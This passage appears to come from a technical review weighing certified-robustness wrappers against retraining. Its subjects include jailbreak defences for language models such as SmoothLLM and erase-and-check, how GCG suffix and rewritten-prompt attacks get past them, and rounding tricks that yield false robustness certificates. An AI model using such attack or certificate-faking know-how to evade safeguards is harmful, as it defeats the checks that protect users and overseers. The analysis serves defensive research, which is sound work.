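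In their example, ε is 5% once six characters of the suffix have changed. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence alters 10% of the prompt. By their formula, each copy then has at least about a 93% chance of defeating the attack, and a vote over ten copies almost never fails.

But this requires the 5% limit to hold for every suffix, and the experiments measure only an average across suffixes. The average would be the same if 5% of suffixes still worked after any change of characters and the rest stopped working after every change. The defence would then fail against that 5%, however many copies it used. The analysis also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the defence, so it gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack, and such a guarantee is the main reason for wanting a certificate.

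In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) alter each copy of the prompt and then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing the text. Their theorem says that a vote over ten copies succeeds at least 95% of the time if each copy has at least an 89% chance of leading to a refusal. This is true of voting in general, but the defender can't know that chance for an attack nobody has seen. The defence took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies and 0.7 seconds with one.

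Tests with attacks can also make randomised defences look stronger than they are. Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG and ran it on 50 harmful requests. Four defences without randomness, including a filter for unnatural text, refused 0% to 2% of the requests on three small models. Three randomised defences, including SmoothLLM, refused 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues attribute most of this difference to randomness disrupting the attacker's search.

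### Rewritten prompts and harmless ones

Lin and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns give the success rates of two attacks, GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, the second of which writes a whole new prompt by combining jailbreak strategies. The last column gives the share of 541 harmless prompts whose instructions the model followed.

| Defence | Added suffix | Rewritten prompt | Instructions followed |
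|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 34% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 1.0% | 38% | 58.0% |

The model dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The difference between the two attacks is more informative. All three defences worked less well against rewritten prompts, and no certificate discussed here covers such prompts. An attacker who writes a new prompt has no fixed original, so there is no small number of changed tokens to count. A certificate would have to cover every prompt with the same meaning, and nobody has formally defined that set.

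The last column shows a large loss of usefulness for ordinary users. If erase-and-check passes accepted prompts on unchanged, it must have rejected about 44% of the harmless prompts that the model would have handled correctly. With GPT-3.5, the share of instructions followed fell from 63.2% to 47.2%. Kumar and colleagues found far fewer false refusals in their suffix tests, where the defence accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. But those prompts were simple requests written by ChatGPT, such as one for a description of Marie Curie's life. Real users send longer and more ambiguous prompts.

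Every additional check increases the chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent error rate of 0.1%, a harmless prompt that needed 531 checks would be rejected about 41% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. Kumar and colleagues limited the problem by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts. The classifier still accepted 99.2% of safe prompts when defending against six scattered tokens, but each prompt took 28 seconds.

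Other false refusals follow from the guarantee itself. A user might quote a harmful request and add, "Explain why an assistant should refuse this." The whole prompt is harmless, but erasing the last sentence leaves the harmful request, so the defence has to reject it. Similarly, Chen and colleagues point out that a suffix of 20 tokens is long enough to turn a harmful request into a safe one. A correct detector should then change its answer, but a certificate for suffixes of that length requires the answer to stay the same.

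### Why long answers have no certificate

Voting works only when answers repeat, as when a classifier gives the same label on 900 of 1,000 copies, and a chat model will rarely write the same page twice. The jailbreak defences therefore reduce each answer to "refused" or "complied" and vote on that. Even where the assumptions hold, their guarantees cover only that judgement, not the content of the answer. In the method of Lin and colleagues, if the vote is to comply, the user receives the model's answer to the original prompt, which was not one of the answers in the vote.

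The defender could instead certify an answer one token at a time. A 500-token answer, with 1,000 copies per token, would take 500,000 runs of the model. If each token's certificate had a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error among the 500 could reach 50%. A successful certificate would guarantee the exact wording, which is more than most users need.

Certificates are more practical when a long answer ends in a short result. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues could compare final numbers, although the reasoning before them remained unprotected. Even there, changing a word may change the right answer, as when a problem says "five" instead of "three". A service could also check finished answers with a safety filter, but an attacker who controls the prompt can influence the answer's wording, so the filter would need its own certificate.

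## The case for deploying a wrapper, premise by premise

For someone with a finished model, the argument for a wrapper rests on five premises.

1. The owner or user cannot or will not retrain the model.
2. The wrapped model is still accurate enough on ordinary inputs.
3. The certificate covers an attack that could happen in use.
4. The delay, cost and refusals are tolerable.
5. The defence improves as better base models and denoisers appear.

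The argument fails if any of the first four is false. The fifth only makes a wrapper more attractive.

### Who cannot retrain, and who would rather not

A customer of an online image classifier cannot retrain it, because the provider keeps the weights private. Salman and colleagues developed denoised smoothing with such customers in mind and tested it on four commercial services (Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai), using only ordinary queries.

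The experiment used 100 random ImageNet pictures and 100 noisy copies of each, with σ = 0.25. The copies were denoised and sent to each service, and the label with the highest confidence counted as that copy's vote. On all four services, denoising gave higher certified accuracy than sending the noisy copies directly. The best denoisers were generally those fine-tuned on surrogate classifiers, even though the surrogates had no connection with the services.

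The test used only 100 pictures, so the margin of error can reach ten percentage points. It also used only 100 copies of each picture, and at this noise level that limits the radius to about 0.375. Salman and colleagues used so few copies because of their budget. Comparing five set-ups (no denoiser and four different denoisers) across the four services took 200,000 queries. When they used 1,000 copies per picture on Azure, certified accuracy rose.

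One protected answer costs 100 times the price of a call, plus the customer's own computing for the denoiser. A certificate from 10,000 copies costs 10,000 times the price of a call. At a fixed price per call, the budget for a million ordinary answers pays for 10,000 protected answers or 100 certificates.

The customer also depends on the provider not to change the model during the calls for a certificate. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that the smoothing proof requires each answer to be independent of earlier queries and answers. If the provider updates the model halfway through 10,000 calls, the votes come from two different classifiers and the certificate is not valid for either. General-purpose services also return several related labels for each picture, so votes may split between "dog" and "mammal", which lowers the radius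 although both labels are right.

Some customers could instead download a public classifier that does the same job and either train it on noisy inputs or add a small adapter. This may cost less than paying for 100 calls per answer, so the first premise is strongest when no public model is good enough.

Providers have the weights and can retrain, but Salman and colleagues suggest that they may still prefer a wrapper, to avoid maintaining and retraining two models that both need separate validation. A wrapper does avoid the second training run, but the provider still has to validate the wrapped model separately. In the ImageNet pipeline of Carlini and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 82.8%, so predictions went from right to wrong for at least about 58 in every 1,000 pictures. The provider needs to know whether these errors are concentrated in classes that matter to customers. Testing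 this takes about 100 passes per picture, and the provider has to repeat it whenever the base model or the denoiser changes.

### How much clean accuracy an owner can give up

Whether a loss of 5.8 points is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has changed by an L2 distance of up to 0.5, and assume that the undefended classifier gets all of these wrong. Its overall accuracy is then

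(1 − q) × 88.6%,

while the wrapped classifier, with its certified accuracy of 71.1%, reaches at least

(1 − q) × 82.8% + q × 71.1%.

The two are equal when q, the share of inputs that attackers alter, is about 7.5%. Below that, the wrapper may cause more errors than it prevents.

Few services face attacks on 7.5% of their inputs, but errors under attack can be much more harmful than ordinary ones. If one such error does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the wrapper is worth using once about one input in 1,200 is an attack. PatchCleanser around an unmodified vision transformer loses only 1.2 points of accuracy, so it is worth using once about 2% of inputs are attacks, even if all errors are equally harmful.

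For other tasks, the loss is too large to justify a wrapper at almost any rate of attack. Certified recovery in segmentation roughly halves output quality on clean images, and denoising works poorly on specialised images such as those of skin lesions. The second premise is false in those cases, at least with current wrappers.

### Whether the certificate covers a realistic attack

An L2 certificate is relevant when an attacker can edit the image file but has a reason to keep the changes small, for example because a person will also look at the picture. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter has no such reason and can crop it, rotate it or add a border, as long as viewers can still see what it shows. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual distance-based threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

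Patch certificates are a better match for cameras, which attackers can target with printed patches. Xiang and colleagues name autonomous vehicles, face authentication and security surveillance as applications at risk. However, a patch can still exceed the size the certificate assumes. When a camera halves its distance to a sticker, the sticker covers four times as much of the picture, so a patch that covers 2% at 20 metres covers about 8% at 10 metres. A defence built for 2% would lose its guarantee as the camera approached. If the system first crops the picture to the object, the sticker's share stays roughly constant.

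Cullen and colleagues make a broader objection in their 2025 position paper, arguing that certified guarantees may currently offer "more security theater than actual security". People who read that a model has a guarantee may stop taking other precautions, although the guarantee excludes many attacks, including hidden triggers planted during training and theft of the model. They also argue that the size of a certified radius means little by itself. There might be many other ordinary pictures from the same dataset within a radius of 2 of an image, or none.

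One example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify this useless classifier at a radius of about 0.34 on every picture.

They consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this but think calling it a guarantee makes complacency likely. The second is that the methods are still meant for technical users, and later developers can make them easier to use. They answer that technical users need to understand the limits too, and that non-technical colleagues may overestimate what a certificate covers.

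Other researchers do state these limits. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on Lipschitz networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), says that no current approach comes close to certifying that an answer is correct, because the model would need to know the true answer at the time of use.

The position paper is more convincing about how people present certificates than about whether to use them. Its prediction of complacency is plausible, but it calls for research on users' expectations without reporting any. Its objections apply equally to certified training. An owner can address many of them by deciding which attacks are realistic before choosing a defence, and by keeping other security measures in place.

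### Rounding errors and false certificates

Even when the threat model is right, rounding can make a certificate false. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for such cases systematically in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. Their attack finds the direction in which the model changes its answer soonest and moves the input that way, almost exactly to the certified radius. It then tries many neighbouring values that differ only in their last digits. The table shows how often the attack found a different answer within the certified radius on MNIST.

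| Model | Certification method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | Exact formula | up to 23.2% |
| Tiny two-class network | β-CROWN | 2.6% |
| Small ten-class network | Exact solver | 15.8% |
| Smoothed network | Randomized smoothing | up to 21.1% |

Most of these successes probably have little practical importance. They depend on the computer's slightly inaccurate measurement of the attack's length. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on the length instead, the highest success rate for the linear digit classifiers fell from 23.2% to 0.16%. In one example, the error in the radius was in the 13th decimal place. A real attacker has no reason to stop at exactly the certified radius, and if a picture is certified to a radius of 0.6 and the attacker is limited to 0.5, the margin of 0.1 is far larger than such errors.

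Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not guarantee that the certificates are correct. Jin and colleagues say it is easy to construct a linear classifier that still has false certificates after subtracting 0.1. They recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain the true value, and reporting the lower end of the final range. With this change, their attack never succeeded on randomly generated linear classifiers.

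The problem is more serious if someone builds a model to exploit rounding, as Voráček and Hein show how to do for randomized smoothing. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum, which can leave traces of the original value in the last digits. A classifier can check whether a noisy value x could have come from a known value a by computing (x − a) + a. The classifier answers 1 if the result is exactly x and 0 otherwise.

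With a = 210/255, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, this classifier returned 1 on essentially every copy of a, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. A black pixel is 0.82 away, within that radius, but the classifier returned 1 on 46% of its noisy copies, so the smoothed prediction there is 0. The smoothing proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap heavily, but in floating-point arithmetic the copies of two large pictures may have almost no exact values in common.

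Voráček and Hein extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, after merging the ten classes into two. They obtained certificates at an L2 radius of 3 for every image, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could apply this trick to an ordinary classifier and pass an official robustness test on images it already knew.

They also provide a version of smoothing that remains sound in computer arithmetic. For images, it takes essentially no extra time, and its certificates were very similar to those from the usual procedure on the ordinary classifiers they tested. Anyone who deploys a smoothing wrapper on images therefore has little reason not to use it.

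Certified training has the same weakness. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined small networks trained for Lipschitz certificates and found no false certificates for test pictures at the usual radii. He then added a constant of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers introduce errors larger than the small differences between classes. Accuracy stayed at 98.3%, but at least 24 of 9,549 certificates became false. On CIFAR-10, a similar change made at least 370 certificates (7.9%) false.

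Murray's certifier accounts for rounding, takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the attacks had shown to be false. Rounding is a bigger problem in number formats with fewer digits. On the original networks, he could construct false certificates only at radii below about 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic, but at radii up to 0.009 in a 16-bit format. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which rounds about eight times more coarsely than the one Murray tested. An owner who also runs the network in bfloat16 should check its certificates for rounding errors.

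Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as a possible solution for networks built to change their behaviour on particular hardware.

Rounding is therefore a reason to use careful software and trustworthy suppliers for either type of defence. Suppliers matter especially for wrappers, because the owner may have downloaded both the base model and the denoiser.

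### Production use and standards

The evidence for the wrappers described so far comes from test sets and from experiments such as the one on commercial services, not from products in daily use. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research projects on certification had remained at low levels of technology readiness. Salman and colleagues call denoised smoothing "only a starting point". An early adopter would therefore have little experience from real use to draw on, for instance about how often users meet refusals.

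Cullen and colleagues suggest following OpenDP, an open-source project that turned research on data privacy into shared, carefully checked software. They also want researchers to compare how much memory and computing time different methods need, and how far each can be run in parallel, so that users can judge which suits them. The annual contest of proof tools makes similar comparisons, but it does not cover randomized smoothing.

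The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 is about assessing the robustness of neural networks, and its second part covers formal methods. More general frameworks rely less on a single test. Two of these, the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, are cited by Cullen and colleagues and call for continuous monitoring of risks. Cullen and colleagues think a small organisation might satisfy its auditors just by recording its certificates, while larger ones will need to decide how certificates should influence other security measures.

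In 2022, before the EU adopted its AI Act, Voráček and Hein expected regulators to check certified robustness in safety-critical systems. Their false certificates show why such a check should not rely on a published test set. A useful record would also include the threat model, attack size, permitted error probability, number format, and exact versions of the base model and wrapper, because changing any of these can invalidate the result.

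### Delay, cost and refusals in three settings

The same wrapper can be practical in one setting and useless in another.

| Setting | Time for an answer | Main cost | What can happen after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening a stored collection | Hours or days | Processor time | A person checks the picture later |
| Paid online interface | Usually seconds | Many calls per answer | The customer tries again or uses another method |
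| Vehicle camera | Fractions of a second | Hardware in the vehicle | There may be no safe alternative |

Offline screening suits wrappers best. At the speeds their developers measured, PatchCleanser would take about two hours to classify 10,000 ImageNet-sized pictures. The diffusion pipeline would take roughly 13 hours on one processor, using 100 noisy copies of each picture. Certifying every picture with 10,000 copies would take about 54 days on one processor, or just over a day on 50. The owner can shorten that time by certifying only the pictures that important decisions depend on.

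For a paid interface, the delay matters less than the bill, because the customer can send many copies of a picture at once if the provider allows it. An attacker can also raise the bill by pushing PatchCleanser from its usual 36 calls per picture to as many as 666, even if the customer reuses repeated results. The customer could refuse any picture that exceeds a set number of calls, but an attacker could then force refusals.

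A vehicle camera leaves far less time. At 30 pictures a second, a new one arrives every 33 milliseconds. PatchCleanser takes 672 milliseconds on average, so each answer would come about 20 pictures late, and a car travelling at 50 km/h would have moved about nine metres. With the diffusion pipeline, it would have moved nearly 70 metres. Extra processors could shorten the delay, but they would have to fit in the car and run continuously.

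Xiang and colleagues say that many patch defences require too much computation for real-world deployment. This seems right for a moving car, but it is too general, because stored pictures can be processed slowly. Their fastest PatchCURE version takes about five milliseconds per picture on their hardware, which would be fast enough for the car's camera, but it is not a wrapper.

### Whether a wrapper improves as models improve

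Salman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a better denoiser might improve their results, and later work confirmed this. Diffusion denoisers and stronger classifiers have since more than doubled the certified accuracy of fixed models on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

Noise training benefits almost as much from a stronger classifier, so this progress does not in itself favour wrappers. But a wrapper lets an owner adopt a new public model or denoiser without another training run, which matters most to owners who replace their base model often.

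Clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to which model to buy or download, because a more accurate base model does not always give more certificates. With PatchCleanser on ImageNet, an unmodified transformer has only 2.5 points more clean accuracy than a ResNet but 18 points more certified accuracy. The owner has to test each candidate inside the wrapper.

Noise and masks remove information that no denoiser or inpainter can reliably restore, so some limits will remain however good these models become. Larger denoisers may also need more compute to run.

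An owner who keeps the same model and wrapper at least keeps the same proven level of protection while attacks improve.

### The case for retraining

A Lipschitz network avoids the repeated passes altogether. Brau and colleagues give the certified L2 radius for a classifier with several classes as

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2),

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.4, the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.5. The network computes both scores anyway in order to answer. With many designs, the owner can also compute the constrained weights once and store them, after which the network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

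Brau and colleagues name two problems that strongly hinder randomized smoothing: it needs a lot of computation, and its guarantees are only probabilistic. The computation is more serious, because a service can make the error probability much smaller with little loss of radius. At the usual error probability of 0.1%, a service that issued a million certificates a day might issue up to 1,000 false ones on average. If it reduced the probability to one in a million, with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius would fall only from 1.60 to about 1.50.

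High query volume favours retraining, because the compute used for training is then spread over many answers. A short time limit favours it even more strongly. A vehicle, for example, may not have time to run 100 passes per query, even if it makes few queries.

Retraining also suits a threat that is unlikely to change. Hu and colleagues set the largest radius used in training at only 1.5 times the radius they wanted to certify, so an owner who later needed a much larger radius would probably have to train again. With a wrapper, the owner can change the noise level or the mask size the same day and then only has to repeat the tests.

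The main drawback of retraining is still the loss of accuracy. Even LipNeXt's best clean accuracy on ImageNet, 57%, would be too low for many services. On easier tasks the loss can be small, which makes retraining a much stronger alternative to a wrapper.

Retraining also narrows the choice of architecture. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, so the owner of a transformer would probably have to replace its architecture as well as its weights.
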